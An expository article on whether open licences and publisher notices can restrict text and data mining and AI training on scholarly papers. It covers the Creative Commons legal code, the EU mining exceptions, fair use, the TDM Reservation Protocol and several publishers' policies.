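# Text-and-data-mining prohibitions in open licences and AI training on scholarly papers

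## Open access papers, their licences and how they become training data

Open access papers are scholarly works that anyone can read online for free. Many also carry an open licence, a standing public permission to copy and reuse the work on stated conditions. Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text or data to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Some authors and publishers try to limit TDM even for their open access papers. They may choose a licence that does not permit commercial use or write their own, and some post a notice beside the licence that reserves the rights to mining and AI training.

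Most of the argument about these limits now concerns large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. Nearly every large corpus includes scholarly papers because, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1*, papers expose a model to technical terms, formal reasoning and long documents. Whether a limit on mining binds the developer depends first on whether copyright law required the developer to get permission.

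### Copyright, licences and exceptions

Copyright gives the author of an original text exclusive rights, chiefly to copy it, distribute it and make derivative works from it. Facts, ideas and statistical relationships stay free for anyone to use. *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), from Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the most common open licences, puts this point at the centre of the dispute over AI. For example, anyone may reuse a melting point that a chemist reports, but copyright restricts copying the chemist's paragraph. The European Union adds a separate right against bulk extraction from databases.

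A licence is a permission from the rightholder, so a user needs one only where copyright would otherwise prohibit the use. A copyright exception allows a use without permission. The main one in the United States is fair use, which courts apply case by case. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the use (usually called opting out). Both apply only to works the user can lawfully access.

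Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore finds that an AI developer in the EU can use a Creative Commons work in three ways: under Article 3, under Article 4 if the rightsholder has not opted out, or by complying with the licence. The licences' own legal code also gives exceptions priority, so a user whose use falls within one need not comply with the licence's terms.

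### The six Creative Commons licences

Creative Commons builds its six licences from four elements. BY requires credit to the author. SA (ShareAlike) requires anyone who shares an adaptation (an altered or derived version) to put it under the same licence. NC (NonCommercial) limits permission to non-commercial purposes. ND (NoDerivatives) does not give permission to share adaptations.

| Licence | Commercial use | Adaptations |
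| --- | --- | --- |
| CC BY | Permitted | May be shared |
| CC BY-SA | Permitted | May be shared under the same licence |
| CC BY-NC | No permission | May be shared non-commercially |
| CC BY-NC-SA | No permission | May be shared non-commercially under the same licence |
| CC BY-ND | Permitted | May be made, not shared |
| CC BY-NC-ND | No permission | May be made non-commercially, not shared |

CC0, with which an author gives up copyright as far as the law allows, is not one of the six. People also use the word "open" differently. Kandpal and colleagues use it only for licences that allow any purpose, so they leave out everything with an NC or ND element. Rick Anderson, a university librarian writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, notes that most people in the field regard only CC BY as fully open access.

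According to Creative Commons' primer on AI training, the BY, SA and ND terms apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. NC applies to every use that needs copyright permission, including a copy that never leaves a company's servers. The legal code defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

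The Creative Commons licence CC BY-ND lets users produce adaptations but not share them, though its ND (NoDerivatives) term is easy to misread as a ban on mining. *Anatomy of a CC License*, a University of Saskatchewan course text, concludes that organisations can mine ND works without breaching the term.

### Where the limits on mining come from

None of the six Creative Commons licences mentions data mining or AI training, not even CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, the most restrictive. Its nearest provisions point towards permission. It grants rights in all media and formats "whether now known or hereafter created", and its section on database rights lets users extract a whole database for non-commercial purposes. The claim in *The machine use of human beings* (Hook, 2026) that many open access licences explicitly prohibit commercial text and data mining therefore fits some publishers' own licences better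 than Creative Commons licences. CC BY-NC restricts all commercial use, and that restriction applies to mining only if mining needs permission.

According to the table in *End user reuse for content published by Elsevier*, CC BY permits commercial mining, but CC BY-NC and CC BY-NC-ND do not. Elsevier also applies its own user licence to some articles that become free to read after an embargo. That licence allows mining only for non-commercial purposes and gives no right to redistribute the article.

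The remaining source of limits is a notice beside the licence, typically in a website's footer. Under the Creative Commons legal code, any arrangement not stated in the licence is "separate from and independent of" it. In the preamble, Creative Commons encourages users to respect licensors' special requests where reasonable, but does not require it. Neither passage settles whether a notice is independently binding under copyright or contract law.

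### Free to read, openly licensed

An article can be free to read and have no licence. Librarians call such articles bronze when they are on the publisher's own site, and the publisher can withdraw access at any time. Hook, using a database owned by his employer, counted 124 million journal articles from 1945 to 2025 and found that 30% were open and a further 10%, some 12 million, were bronze. One bronze article, free to read but with no licence that permits copying, is a physics classic from 2000 in which Smith and colleagues reported the first composite material with simultaneously negative permeability and permittivity.

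Small collections show the same mixture of licences. *EpiLens* (2026), which presents a system for retrieving knowledge from epidemiology papers, sorted 214 papers by licence before sending any text to an outside AI provider. Only 122 had a Creative Commons licence or were in the public domain, and 40 of those carried an NC or ND term. The excluded papers included three under Elsevier's user licence, seven that publishers had opened temporarily during the COVID-19 pandemic and two free copies with no stated licence.

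CC BY now covers close to half of open articles across the literature. Hook puts its share at 47% for 2025, up from 21% in 2000. In the same data, NC and ND licences together make up about a third in every year since 1990, and 11% of open articles in 2025 have no recorded licence. *How Open Is "Open"?* (2026), by the consultants Pollock and Staines, gives a similar 46% for CC BY over 2015 to 2024, and about 15% for CC BY-NC-ND. Another 28% fall into a catch-all group of government, software-style and publisher-specific licences; without that group, CC BY's share is 64%. Pollock and Staines also estimate, in *How Open Is "Open" Over Time?* (2026), that about half of all journal articles from 2024 remain under full copyright, whether or not they are open access.

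These shares are only as accurate as the licence metadata they are based on. Hook found eight articles in one issue of the *New Journal of Physics* that the index Unpaywall lists as CC BY, although their PDFs show the publisher's copyright line and no licence. Kandpal and colleagues did not take papers from OpenAlex, the index that Pollock and Staines rely on, because they did not trust its licence labels. A developer who filters by licence will therefore wrongly include some papers and wrongly exclude others.

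### The main sources of scholarly text

Publishers' sites hold the final versions of papers, usually as web pages and PDFs, and the terms differ by journal. Open articles in hybrid journals, which also publish subscription papers, tend to have more restrictive licences. Pollock and Staines find that 20% of these open articles are under CC BY-NC-ND.

PubMed Central, the free biomedical archive of the US National Institutes of Health, holds 11.8 million articles, but only some are available for reuse. Its *PMC Article Datasets* include an open access subset of millions of papers, grouped by licence. One group is cleared for commercial use and contains papers under CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC BY-ND. Another contains papers under the three NC licences, and a third contains papers with a custom licence or no machine-readable licence. A separate dataset holds several hundred thousand accepted manuscripts,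 which by default include a line stating that the file is available for text mining. No Creative Commons licence expresses that permission in those terms. PubMed Central allows automated retrieval only through four named services and prohibits bulk downloading by any other route. Users are responsible for complying with each article's terms.

arXiv is the largest preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science, and held 2,989,000 records in March 2026 according to Wang and Zhang, in *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure*. Authors pick a licence when they submit. The traditional choice is arXiv's own, which lets arXiv distribute the paper and grants nothing to anybody else. In 2019 about 92% of submissions used it, against 3.4% for CC BY.

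On 9 November 2020, arXiv reordered its licence menu, putting CC BY at the top and adding CC BY-NC-ND. Wang and Zhang compared papers from the 90 days before and after the change and estimate that it raised the share under CC BY or CC BY-SA by 27.8 percentage points, from a base of 5.8%. They included only papers with a single version, because arXiv's public metadata records one licence per paper and no history of earlier ones. The mix of licences changes more slowly across all arXiv papers than among new ones. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) puts the share of all arXiv papers under licences it accepts as open at about 15%, and arXiv's help page *Reuse Requests* still describes the "overwhelming majority" as being under the site's own licence. arXiv releases all its metadata, including abstracts, under CC0.

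### From paper to model

A paper enters a model's training data through a download, either by a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) or from a bulk service, which leaves a complete copy on the developer's storage. Smithers (2026) reports in *Open Access Content and AI* that AI scraping disrupted two services for open access books in 2025.

Text extraction makes another copy, and the method depends on the source. For peS2o, a widely used collection of papers, the builders started from text that the program Grobid had extracted from PDFs into structured files. They then removed papers that were too short, not in English, or had faulty metadata or too many character-recognition errors. Kandpal and colleagues kept only the 6.3 million peS2o papers that were under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, or in the public domain. They took PubMed Central articles as XML and converted them to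 plain markup. For arXiv, they converted LaTeX source files to web pages and then to text.

The cleaned text goes into a corpus, often mixed with web pages, books and code. The corpus is a lasting copy that the developer may pass on. It can have its own licence, which misleads people. Dolma and FineWeb, two large public corpora, use ODC-By. A CC BY-NC-ND paper in Dolma keeps its own licence because, as Kandpal and colleagues point out, ODC-By covers the collection and does not change the copyright in each document.

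In its 2025 report on generative AI, the US Copyright Office found that downloading works, moving them between storage media and modifying them "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, stresses that the curation stage alone can produce several copies of one work. Fair use may still excuse this copying.

In training, software feeds the text through the model in batches, holding each batch briefly in computer memory. The model predicts each next piece of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The Copyright Office regards this too as reproduction but leaves open, as a question of fact, whether such copies last long enough to count under US law. Luth identifies a similar possibility in Europe, where the directive's preamble accepts that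 some mining involves no reproduction, or only temporary copies that an older exception already covers. This offers little help to anyone who first builds a corpus, since those copies stay on disk.

Once training ends, the model no longer needs the corpus. Its weights mostly encode patterns across many texts, but they sometimes store a passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it, which is called memorisation. According to Jenner & Block's summary, the Copyright Office's view is that weights holding memorised text can be a copy of that text even though nobody can read it there directly, much as a compressed file can. Creative Commons says memorisation is generally uncommon, but also that the only current way to detect it is to find output substantially similar to the original. Its judgement is therefore based on what people have managed to extract.

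The last stage is release, when the developer publishes the weights or sells access to the model. If the weights contain a memorised passage, publishing them distributes a copy, and a prompt that draws the passage out produces another. Unless the developer has already published the corpus, release is the first public sharing, and so the first point at which the credit, ShareAlike and NoDerivatives terms can apply. Looking up a paper to answer a chatbot user's question is a separate use, and Smithers notes that the source is much easier to identify there than in a trained model.

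### An illustrative paper

In an invented example, four computational biologists post a preprint on arXiv in early 2023 under CC BY 4.0. A journal accepts the paper that autumn, and the authors keep the copyright, give the publisher an exclusive licence to publish, and choose CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 for the final article. The footer of the publisher's website reserves the rights to text and data mining and AI training, but the PDF shows only the Creative Commons licence. The publisher deposits a copy without the footer in PubMed Central, which places it in the non-commercial group of its open access subset. A company then collects papers for a model it intends to sell.

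The company could find nearly the same text in three places. The arXiv licence permits commercial copying, and the authors' later choice of CC BY-NC-ND does not withdraw that permission, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. The permission covers only the preprint, not any changes the authors made during peer review. PubMed Central has the final text under a licence that gives no permission for commercial use. On the publisher's site, the text carries the same licence and the footer.

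If the company needs permission to copy, the preprint's licence gives it but the final article's licence does not. If a copyright exception covers the copying, neither licence's conditions apply, and only the footer might still restrict the company. It may be hard to establish afterwards which copy the company used, because developers routinely remove near-duplicates from a corpus, and the remaining version may reach the model as plain text without its licence line.

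## The view that an open licence cannot forbid what the law already allows

Lisa Janicke Hinchliffe, a former University of Illinois librarian who now advises publishers, argues in The Scholarly Kitchen that authors who expect a Creative Commons licence to keep their papers out of AI training have misunderstood what a licence does. Even CC BY-NC-ND gives users more freedom than copyright alone does, and none of the six licences can forbid a use that the law already allows.

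Hinchliffe compares text mining to converting copyrighted text into braille or audio for disabled readers, which US law allows and an author's choice of licence cannot prevent. A critic may likewise quote an article whatever its licence. So if a company's mining of a text to train a model is fair use, she argues, a NonCommercial term does not make it illegal. The term still applies to a publisher who reprints the article in a paywalled anthology, because reprinting needs permission.

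Her closing remark that the licences "have no role in constraint" goes a little too far. An author who picks CC BY-NC over CC BY does restrict the anthology publisher more, though never more than copyright alone would. One reader of her article added that if fair use covers training, authors who regret choosing CC BY should know that their licence is not what allowed OpenAI to use their papers.

The principle predates the dispute over language models. Communia, a European association that defends the public domain, applied it to text and data mining in *The Limits of Copyright* (2015). Creative Commons took a related position in 2019, after news broke that IBM had built a facial recognition dataset largely from openly licensed Flickr photographs. Creative Commons replied that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance, as its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir,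 recalls in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026).

### The legal code, clause by clause

Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, which dates from 2013, states this principle in two clauses. Under section 2(a)(2), "this Public License does not apply" where an exception or limitation applies to someone's use. The definitions cover fair use, fair dealing and any other exception to copyright or similar rights. This includes the EU's mining exceptions, and Creative Commons' *CC Statement on the TDM Exception Art 4 DSM* (2021) classes Article 4 as an exception on this basis.

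Section 8(a) is broader. It rules out any reading of the licence that would restrict or put conditions on a use that "could lawfully be made without permission". This includes uses that need no exception because copyright does not cover them, such as collecting facts.

Both clauses begin "For the avoidance of doubt", which lawyers use to introduce a point they think the rest of the text already makes, and here it does. The licence grants only the "Licensed Rights", which Creative Commons defines as the copyright and similar rights that apply to the user's own use. If none applies, there is nothing to license. Similarly, the definition of adapted material covers only modifications that require the rightholder's permission.

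Under the licence's opening sentence, a user accepts the terms "By exercising the Licensed Rights". A developer who copies under an exception exercises none of those rights. So even if the licence is treated as a contract, the developer, on the natural reading, never agrees to the NonCommercial term or any other. This reasoning does not extend to a website's own terms, which a developer might accept in some other way.

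Section 2(a)(5) bars people who pass a paper on from adding terms or technical locks that restrict the next recipient. It applies to those who use the work under the licence, so it does not stop the rightholder who chose the licence from posting a notice beside the work. However, according to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026), a rightholder who adds restrictions that limit the licence's permissions may no longer present the work as Creative Commons-licensed. Under this trademark rule, the rightholder loses only the use of the name.

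### Three questions about mining

*Content mining*, a guide on the Creative Commons wiki, turns these clauses into a test. The user first asks whether the mining needs permission under copyright or a similar right. If it does not, the user can disregard the licence. Creative Commons expects this to be the case often, perhaps mostly, because an exception applies. Database rights may change the answer in the EU and a few other countries, such as Mexico and South Korea, because extracting much of a database can need permission even where copyright does not require it.

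If the mining does need permission, the works a miner may use depend on whether the purpose is primarily commercial. Non-commercial miners may use works under any of the six licences, but commercial miners must exclude works under the three with an NC term.

Whether the output is an adaptation of the mined material affects only what the user may share. An analysis of the findings is not an adaptation, but a dataset may be if it is a modified version of the original. A trained model is harder to classify, because it resembles an analysis to the extent that its weights hold statistical patterns and a dataset to the extent that they hold memorised passages.

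A company may mine a CC BY-ND paper for profit even if mining needs permission, because ND limits only sharing. Section 2(a)(4) also permits the technical changes needed to use a work in another format, and provides that such changes never produce adapted material. Extracting plain text from a PDF therefore probably does not create an adaptation.

Varina Jones-Reid, a member of the open research team at Aberdeen, reads ND differently in the University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* (2024). She takes it to prevent any reuse other than reproducing the whole work, and concludes that it would seem to rule out training. Many authors understand ND this way, but this reading does not match the text of version 4.0. It is closer to version 3.0, whose ND licences gave no right to make adaptations beyond technical changes of format. Developers may therefore do less with papers that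 still carry a 3.0 ND licence.

### What brings each element into play

The licence's wording determines when each element applies, but only if the developer needs permission.

| Element | Place in version 4.0 | What brings it into play | Point in a model's development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BY | Condition in section 3 | Sharing the work or an adaptation | Publishing the corpus, or a model that contains protected text |
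| SA | Condition in section 3 | Sharing an adaptation | Publishing an altered corpus, or the model if it is an adaptation |
| ND | Limit on the grant in section 2(a)(1) | Sharing an adaptation | As for SA |
| NC | Limit on the grant in section 2(a)(1) | Any use that needs permission | First download onwards |

The attribution condition begins "If You Share the Licensed Material", so a developer who publishes a corpus must give credit. The licence accepts any reasonable manner of giving credit, so a link to a page with the required information may be enough.

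Whether ShareAlike applies to a trained model depends on whether the model is an adaptation of the papers it was trained on. Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, examine this in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (2024) and find serious problems with using the licences' concept of adapted material to reach trained models, curated datasets or output. If the EU's mining exceptions prevail over the licence, a developer can train on the work without taking on any ShareAlike duty, and Szkalej and Senftleben think imposing one on the model's output would then be very difficult, perhaps impossible. That would be a problem for people who chose ShareAlike so that whatever others built from their work would stay open. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that Creative Commons users could reserve their copyright and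 permit training only in exchange for ShareAlike duties on the model, though this would mean giving up the rule that exceptions take precedence over the licence.

The NC term differs from the others because it limits the grant itself. Section 2(a)(1) of the NC licences lets a user "reproduce and Share" the work for non-commercial purposes only, so even a private commercial copy falls outside the permission. Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, argues on his blog TechnoLlama that training neither shares nor adapts a work, so the licence's requirements do not arise. That is persuasive for BY, SA and ND, but for NC he has to rely on copyright exceptions, because copying alone is enough to trigger the term.

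Whether CC BY-NC allows a use depends on the purpose of the use, not the kind of organisation. A university that trains a model to sell it has a problem under the licence, while a company that builds a dataset purely for public research may not. A non-profit can therefore lawfully assemble a corpus of CC BY-NC papers and publish it with credit, but a company that downloads the same corpus for a commercial model has no permission to copy it.

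### When the licence applies and a developer breaks it

Under section 6(a), a user who fails to comply with the licence automatically loses all rights under it, with no need for notice from the rightholder. The rights return if the user fixes the violation within 30 days of discovering it, though the rightholder can still seek remedies for it. A user can easily add missing credit, but the licence does not specify how a developer would fix a violation that involves a commercial copy already used to train a model, since deleting the corpus would not change the model.

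What a rightholder can win depends on whether they can sue for infringement or only for breach of contract. A contract claim usually depends on proving a financial loss, and the loss from ignoring a free licence is hard to measure. Copyright law offers injunctions and, in the United States, damages set by statute for works registered in time.

The leading US decision is Jacobsen v. Katzer (Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 2008). Robert Jacobsen ran an open source project for controlling model railways, and a competitor copied its files without the credit and notices that the licence required. The trial court saw this as at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed because the licence gave permission "provided that" users met its terms, which made those terms conditions, and someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright. Creative Commons,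 which had filed a brief in the case, uses similarly conditional language in version 4.0. The grant is "Subject to the terms and conditions" of the licence, and section 3 makes the exercise of the rights "expressly" subject to the conditions in that section. Szkalej and Senftleben reach the same result for Europe, where a user who disregards a ShareAlike condition acts without authorisation and infringes.

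Courts in later cases have read the licence terms closely. Great Minds, a publisher of school mathematics materials, sued FedEx Office and then Office Depot for charging schools to photocopy its CC BY-NC-SA materials. The Second Circuit in 2018 and the Ninth Circuit in 2019 both ruled for the copy shops, because the schools were the licensees, their purpose was non-commercial, and they could pay others to do the copying. By that reasoning, a university training a non-commercial model could probably rent computers from a commercial cloud provider.

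In Philpot v. Independent Journal Review, a news site had used a photographer's openly licensed picture of the musician Ted Nugent without giving credit. The Fourth Circuit rejected the site's fair use defence in 2024. As Hinchliffe's view predicts, the missing credit mattered only because fair use failed. None of these cases involved AI training.

### The September 2026 guidance

Creative Commons reviewed its advice in 2026 and kept it. *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the earlier advice assumed human reusers, an assumption that fits less well now that machines read so much of the work. The new document, *Guidance on CC Licensing in the Age of AI*, still tells authors to choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals and to mark their work clearly with its title, author, source and licence. Shanna Hollich, who manages training at Creative Commons,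 reproduces the summary in her slides *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*. The summary warns that stricter licences may make a work less usable, especially for people, "while doing little to prevent AI usage".

Creative Commons Greece's *Οι άδειες Creative Commons στην εποχή της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek-language account of the document, gives the reasons. A legal reason is that exceptions in the EU, Japan and the United States already cover several kinds of AI use, so the licence terms never take effect for those uses. A practical reason is that many AI developers believe anything under a Creative Commons licence is free to use, and many commercial systems have used NonCommercial material regardless. Meanwhile, authors, researchers and publishers are moving to stricter licences in protest, which reduces the material open to researchers, teachers and archivists. Creative Commons'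 *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) gives the example that a restrictive licence may prevent translation while training goes ahead.

The practical reason is weaker than the legal one. Companies have ignored NC terms, which shows that the terms are poorly enforced, but an author might reasonably conclude that someone ought to enforce them. The legal reason holds only where an exception applies. Given this uncertainty, Jones-Reid suggests that authors act as if training needs permission, since if it doesn't, they can't stop it anyway. The choice of licence then matters only if permission is needed, in which case she expects NC would "probably" stop a company like Microsoft or Google. An author who chooses NC gains that possible protection but certainly loses commercial reuse they would have welcomed. Creative Commons thinks this is a bad trade. It admits in *CC License Guidance*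 that the only way for an author to guarantee that AI won't use a work is not to share it at all.

Creative Commons considered rewriting the licences and decided against it for now. The licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, so using them to control other uses would change what they are. Creative Commons' users are also deeply divided over any attempt to control uses beyond copyright, which some regard as a betrayal and others as essential. Tumadóttir accepts that this leaves people who want to share openly with few ways to set conditions on AI use, and that some respond by closing access altogether.

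Creative Commons' alternative is a separate project called CC Signals. It began as a set of preferences that authors could express and developers could choose to respect, but people Creative Commons consulted said that preferences without enforcement shift little power. According to Hollich, the project now includes a standard contract, separate from the licences, that would bind developers who want bulk access to a collection, with public testing due in early 2027.

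### What the argument leaves unsettled

Hinchliffe argues that a licence adds no prohibition if training is already lawful, but neither her reasoning nor the legal code establishes that it is. People who repeat the argument sometimes leave out this condition. Jaena Manson, answering a question for the Rosalind Franklin University library in December 2025, wrote that authors cannot use a Creative Commons licence to restrict training because training "is considered a fair use". US courts have ruled both ways on whether it is.

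Creative Commons has become more cautious about this view. In *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023), it wrote that there were "strong arguments" that training generative models would be fair use in most cases. Its January 2026 brief describes the question as hotly contested, with more than 50 lawsuits in the United States alone. Its April 2026 update acknowledges that licence conditions do not apply to training in many cases, but says they "might" in others.

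A Canadian reader of Hinchliffe's article raised a further difficulty, a major unresolved debate about whether people can lose their fair dealing rights by accepting a licence. Fair dealing is an exception in Canadian law, similar but not identical to fair use. The usual example is a university's contract for a publisher's journals, which may forbid the library to lend articles to other libraries or post them for a class. The reader saw no legal reason why Creative Commons licences would be treated differently, unless they expressly preserved fair dealing.

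Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences preserves fair dealing by name, so the Canadian debate casts doubt on the view mainly where a publisher has written its own open access licence without such a clause. In her reply, Hinchliffe points out that a library contract sets conditions for getting access to articles, while a Creative Commons licence only adds permissions for people who already have access. She agrees that it is unresolved how far a contract can override copyright exceptions.

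### The illustrative paper

The company in the invented example can apply the Creative Commons test to its three copies. If fair use covers its copying in the United States, the test ends at the first question. In that case, the authors' move from CC BY on the preprint to CC BY-NC-ND on the final article does not stop the company, although it does stop a colleague from posting a translation of the final version.

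If the company needs permission, its commercial purpose means it can use only the arXiv preprint. Downloading either of the other copies would then infringe copyright, even if the company published none of the text. If the trained model reproduces a paragraph from the preprint, the company can rely on the preprint's CC BY licence, provided it gives credit. That licence does not cover paragraphs added during peer review.

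Where commercial mining needs permission, CC BY-NC-ND already withholds it, so the publisher's footer places no further restriction on this company. In the EU, the footer might matter at the first question of the test, because a valid reservation would remove the exception that companies can use. The answer would then depend on a notice that the licence does not refer to.

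## The view that publishers can reserve data mining in open access papers

Publishers who reserve data mining can accept everything Hinchliffe says about licences, because their argument starts from Article 4, the EU mining exception that companies can use. A rightholder's reservation removes a work from that exception, as UCL Press, an open access university press, explains to its authors. A company then needs permission to copy the work. CC BY-NC and CC BY-NC-ND give that permission only for non-commercial purposes, so a company building a model to sell has to ask whoever controls the commercial rights.

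This is consistent with the licences' legal code. Under Section 2(a)(2), the licence does not apply where an exception does, and Article 4 no longer applies after a valid reservation. The licence still forbids nothing, but it does not cover the commercial developer, who can no longer rely on Article 4 to copy the paper. UCL Press adds that it remains uncertain whether the mining exceptions cover AI training. If they do not, the developer needs permission even without a reservation.

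A reservation has much less effect on a CC BY paper. The developer loses the Article 4 exception, but the licence permits commercial copying, so training can go ahead if the developer meets the licence's credit condition, which would not have applied under Article 4. The same is true of CC BY-SA and CC BY-ND, which also permit private commercial copying. The publishers' view therefore matters most for papers with an NC term and for free articles with no open licence.

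A reservation also does not bind research organisations mining for scientific research under Article 3, and fair use in the United States does not depend on whether the rightholder has objected. SPARC, a library coalition that promotes open access, asked Kyle Courtney, Harvard Library's director of copyright policy, about the new mining notices in Elsevier's and Wiley's website footers. In SPARC's *All TDM & AI Rights Reserved?* (2024), he says they probably do not change the fair use case, though they might bind some users as contract terms.

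Some defenders of reservations also appeal to the original purpose of open access. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Open Access AI Conundrum* (2025) argues that the movement's founders had human readers in mind and, although they considered text mining, could not foresee language models. But the Budapest Open Access Initiative, the movement's founding declaration of 2002, lists passing articles "as data to software" among the uses that open access should permit. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *What AI Asks of Open Access* (2026), a contributor from PLOS, a fully open access publisher, argues that open access was a means of speeding up science and does not naturally conflict with AI, provided that trust and integrity survive.

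### How publishers write a reservation

STM (2025), the trade association of scholarly publishers, issued technical recommendations on 30 September 2025 that assume a general notice such as "All rights reserved" already reserves mining. STM does not advise its members to rely on such a notice. It warns that without machine-readable signals, miners can claim that the directive lets them mine everything they can lawfully access, specifically including open access content, even for commercial purposes.

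STM therefore recommends that publishers print a sentence on every web page and PDF reserving all rights, "including for text and data mining, AI training, and similar technologies". It also recommends repeating the sentence in a metadata field, where it thinks the text "might" count as machine-readable. In an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, Haralambos Marmanis of the licensing broker Copyright Clearance Center goes further, making the disputed claim that plain English is already machine-readable. He says that developers who do not read it have chosen not to.

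STM also gives high priority to blocking unwelcome crawlers with a firewall and to listing them in robots.txt, a file in which a site asks named crawlers to stay away. Robots.txt is an imprecise tool because it governs the collection of pages for any reason, and a publisher usually wants search engines to index its articles. W3C's *Goals and Requirements for a Technical Solution*, from the group that designed a separate signal for mining, requires that using the signal not affect indexing or search ranking.

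Another recommendation is to attach mining terms to an article's DOI, its permanent identifier, through the registry Crossref. A developer could then look up the terms wherever it found the article. STM acknowledges that these signals, unlike a firewall, do not physically prevent copying.

### The TDM Reservation Protocol

The separate signal is the TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep (Le Meur, 2024). A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the final version in May 2024, but it is not an official W3C standard. A publisher assigns the value 1 to content whose mining rights it reserves and 0 to content whose mining rights it does not. It can also link to a policy with contact details and the terms of a mining licence. A crawler must treat any other value, such as "yes", as if the publisher had set none.

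A crawler that follows the protocol looks for the value in this order:

1. Before collecting anything, it checks the site for a file called tdmrep.json, which can set different values for different folders.
2. With each page or document it downloads, it reads the HTTP header, the technical information a server sends along with the content. A value there replaces the one from the file.
3. If the download is a web page, it checks the tags in the page's code, and a value there replaces the earlier one.
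4. If the download is a PDF or an e-book, it checks the metadata inside the document, which likewise takes priority.

If a step finds no value, the earlier value stands, so a publisher can treat open access papers differently from the rest of its site. In STM's example, a publisher sets the value to 1 in the header for the whole site, because even an open access article's web page contains other material the publisher owns. It sets the value to 0 inside the open access PDFs, and the crawler should then treat them as unreserved. If a publisher forgets to set the 0, its CC BY papers stay marked as reserved.

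The layers can also conflict with each other and with other standards. Le Meur recommends that a publisher use only one of the techniques, but STM recommends several. Le Meur also warns that TDMRep metadata triggers errors in software that checks PDFs against PDF/A, the format for long-term archiving.

The designers of the reservation protocol expected academic publishers to reserve data mining rights in free articles. W3C's *Use Cases* describes a fictional platform, ACADM, that puts its articles online for free, marks every page and PDF as reserved and sells mining licences. Another fictional publisher sets the reservation value to 0 to show miners outside Europe that they don't need to ask permission. In the same document, miners outside the EU ask permission whenever a publisher sets no value, which overlooks fair use and Japan's copyright exception for data mining.

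Few crawlers appear to use the protocol. No major crawler operator has publicly committed to honouring it, according to *TDM reservation (TDMRep)*, an anonymous technical guide on specification.website.

### Elsevier's policy, licence by licence

Elsevier publishes its mining terms on a page that is itself titled *TDM Reservation Protocol*. The terms depend on the article's licence.

| Licence on the article | Mining Elsevier allows | Conditions |
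| --- | --- | --- |
| CC BY, its version for intergovernmental organisations, and the UK Open Government Licence | Any purpose | Give credit, link to the licence and indicate changes |
| CC BY-NC | Non-commercial | As for CC BY |
| CC BY-NC-SA | Non-commercial | As for CC BY, and share adaptations under the same licence |
| CC BY-NC-ND, its version for intergovernmental organisations, and Elsevier's own user licence | Non-commercial | As for CC BY, and do not distribute modified material |
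| Everything else | None without consent | Ask by email |

 

Ong (2025), in *Open?*, a post for the non-profit Authors Alliance, writes that the footers of Elsevier and Wiley apply even to CC BY articles. Elsevier's terms contradict this for its own articles, since they allow commercial mining under CC BY. Under its *Elsevier Text and Data Mining (TDM) License*, the licence the author chose also determines how open access content may be mined. Ong is right, though, that a reader who sees only the footer would think it covers CC BY articles. Elsevier's machine-readable notice doesn't distinguish between licences either. It applies one rule to all content, exempting Article 3 research and requiring everyone else to get consent, so a crawler can't detect the distinctions that Elsevier makes on its web page for human readers.

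The wording is a problem for Elsevier too. Its terms expressly reserve mining rights only in "all other content". For CC BY-NC articles, they allow non-commercial mining and forbid commercial use, but do not use the word "reserved". To show that it has taken those articles out of Article 4, Elsevier would have to rely on the footer or the machine-readable rule, or argue that the non-commercial condition is itself a reservation.

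### Other publishers' notices

BMJ Group's *Text and data mining (TDM) policy* (2026) avoids that difficulty. It permits mining of open access articles within the terms of each article's Creative Commons licence, for example only non-commercial mining under CC BY-NC. It prohibits all other mining, including for AI training, and declares the prohibition an express reservation under Article 4(3). The reservation therefore covers commercial mining of a CC BY-NC paper but not mining of a CC BY paper. Of these notices, BMJ Group's matches the publishers' argument most closely.

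IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, lets the Creative Commons licence govern AI use of its gold open access articles (those made open in the journal on publication). Other commercial mining needs IOP's written agreement.

The Royal Society of Chemistry (RSC) makes no such exemption. Its *Licensing for AI and TDM applications* reserves the right to prohibit mining "for any purpose", except where the law does not let a publisher limit it. On the same page, RSC offers companies licences to train language models on its journals. If an RSC article is under CC BY, a developer can still rely on that licence, because it is irrevocable.

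Wiley's position statement of April 2025 also contains no open access exemption. It requires AI developers to get authorisation before using "Wiley content" to develop, train or implement AI (Research Information, *Wiley issues position statement on AI content "scraping"*). *Publisher Wiley tells AI developers* (Buntz, 2025) describes the statement as covering literature that Wiley owns. That reading might exclude open access articles whose authors keep the copyright, but the phrase "Wiley content" does not settle this.

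MDPI, a fully open access publisher, takes the opposite approach. Its *AI & Open Science Usage Policy* (2026), a file on its website addressed to AI systems, allows developers to copy full articles and train models on them, including for commercial use if they respect the licence. MDPI asks them to preserve attribution and encourages them to name it publicly as a source of training data. It earns most of its income from authors' fees, so it has less to lose than a publisher that sells access or AI licences.

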